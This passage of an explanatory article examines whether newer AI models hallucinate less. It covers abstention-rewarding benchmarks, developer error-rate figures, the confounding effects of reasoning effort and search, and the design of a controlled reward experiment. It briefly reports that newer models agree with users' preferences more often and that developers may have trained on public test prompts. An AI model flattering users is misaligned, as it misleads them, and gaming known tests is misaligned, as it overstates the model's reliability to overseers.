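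Developers' incentives may be changing too. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues found that nearly all the influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now lists AA-Omniscience as one of the nine tests that make up the company's overall ranking, so training a model to guess works against a developer who wants to rank highly.

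### What developers report

Developers' own figures for their late-2026 models also show large improvements, but outsiders can't easily repeat the tests. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) gives OpenAI's results on an internal set of prompts designed to provoke factual errors. It covers GPT-6.1 Terra and its predecessor at two settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much a model works through a problem before answering.

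| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.6 Terra: error rate | GPT-6.1 Terra: error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 53.6% | 16.7% |
| Maximum | about 22% | 4.3% |

At low effort, the new model made errors on one prompt in six, compared with more than half for the older model. OpenAI chose prompts that cause errors, so neither figure measures how often the models make errors in ordinary use. InfoCity's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.1 Terra* (2026) notes the company's warning that results in everyday conversations may differ. The error rate alone also doesn't show whether the model found more right answers or declined to answer more often. OpenAI says that Terra is more likely than its predecessor to admit when it has met an obstacle or a limit.

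Anthropic's test for Claude Opus 5.5 was closer to real work. According to Exame (2026), models had to write financial reports, and an automatic checker examined every number and citation. A report failed if it contained even one invented item. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 passed 16 of 18 attempts and earlier models passed none.

This is a demanding standard, like the all-or-nothing reward for long answers. The difference from earlier models is too large to be luck, but with only 18 attempts, the new model's true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 65 to 99 per cent. The improvement could also come from copying figures more carefully from documents, which is a different skill from recognising that a fact is missing.

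### The decline of the invented reference

Invented academic references were among the best-known hallucinations of early chatbots. In late 2026, researchers checked whether this and other published faults persisted. According to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, which summarises a report in *Nature*, they collected 50 widely cited traits of language models from publications between late 2022 and late 2025, then gave the original prompts to 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026.

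The newer models almost never invented references, and some never did. Nearly half of the 50 traits had mostly disappeared, on average about 16 months after the publication that described them. Three had become stronger: newer models approved of users' preferences more often, favoured their own writing more, and were worse at producing random numbers. The increased approval would be expected if developers still reward answers that people like, although the retest didn't cover how the models had learned it.

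The analysis appeared in a blog post and was not peer reviewed. Reusing the original prompts makes old and new results easy to compare, but it may exaggerate the improvement because those prompts had been public for months or years. Developers could have trained on them or corrected the faults they revealed. A model might then pass the old test and still invent a reference for a different prompt.

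A lower hallucination rate also doesn't necessarily mean fewer hallucinations in total. Maxim Topaz, a medical AI researcher at Columbia University, pointed out that fabricated references in scientific papers have increased since 2023. He thinks this is probably because more people use language models, including older ones. If models invented references half as often but people used them four times as much, the number of invented references would double.

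### What caused the improvement?

None of these results shows that behaviour-oriented rewards made released models hallucinate less. Developers may change a model's size, training data, fine-tuning examples, search tools, hidden instructions and rewards between releases, and they usually report the combined effect.

In OpenAI's figures for Terra, raising the older model's reasoning effort from low to maximum cut its error rate by about 31 percentage points without retraining. Replacing it with the newer model at low effort cut the rate by 37 points. Someone comparing two releases that ran at different effort settings could easily mistake one effect for the other.

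Search can have a similar effect. A model that looks up a reference doesn't have to produce it from memory, so it may stop inventing references without getting better at detecting when it lacks information. It could start inventing them again when the search fails or the user turns search off.

More knowledge also reduces errors. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 40 wrong, and abstains on 10. Here are two possible successors.

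| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50 | 40 | 10 | 80% | 10 |
| Successor that knows more | 70 | 24 | 6 | 80% | 46 |
| Successor that guesses less | 50 | 10 | 40 | 20% | 40 |

A model's successor can make fewer errors and earn a much higher net score without changing how it handles questions it can't answer. GPT-5.5 mostly fits this pattern. Its score rose 14 points over GPT-5.4's, and Artificial Analysis attributes most of that gain to knowledge and only a little to fewer hallucinations.

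Even a clear change in a model's behaviour doesn't show that a particular reward caused it. In OpenAI's 2025 comparison on SimpleQA, the newer small model abstained far more than the older one, although both could recall about the same amount. A ternary reward could produce that pattern, but so could fine-tuning on examples of "I don't know" or a preference reward trained on ratings from people told to mark down unsupported claims.

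### What a controlled comparison would need

A fair test would start with several copies of the same large model, taken after supervised fine-tuning. Researchers would train them on the same questions for the same number of updates, changing only the reward. One copy might be rewarded only for correct answers, another with a ternary reward, and a third with a Brier-based reward. Each reward would need several training runs, because a single run can collapse or recover by chance.

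All the copies would then answer the same new questions at the same effort setting, both with and without search. The researchers would report correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. After each abstention, they would ask the model for its best guess to find out whether it could have answered correctly. They would also apply a confidence cut-off to the copy trained only for correctness, since a reward for abstaining is worthwhile only if it works better than the cut-off.

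Grading needs care because a model's score can change without any further training. When Amatya and colleagues scored one model twice on the same 64 prompts, its F1 differed by 1.5 points, about as much as some of the gains they were measuring. Replacing GPT-4o with another grader raised the untrained model's TruthfulQA accuracy from 41.6 to 46.6 per cent, a larger gain than any of the five training methods achieved. The same model's score changed by about 19 points on a newly generated version of FactAlign's test questions. The copies would therefore need to be tested on the same questions with the same grader, preferably one that hadn't supplied the reward.

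TruthRL's comparison of binary and ternary rewards met several of these conditions, but it used models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Only the companies that own the largest models can run the experiment on them. They could publish how often two versions differing only in their reward answered correctly, answered incorrectly or declined to answer, without revealing the rest of their training.
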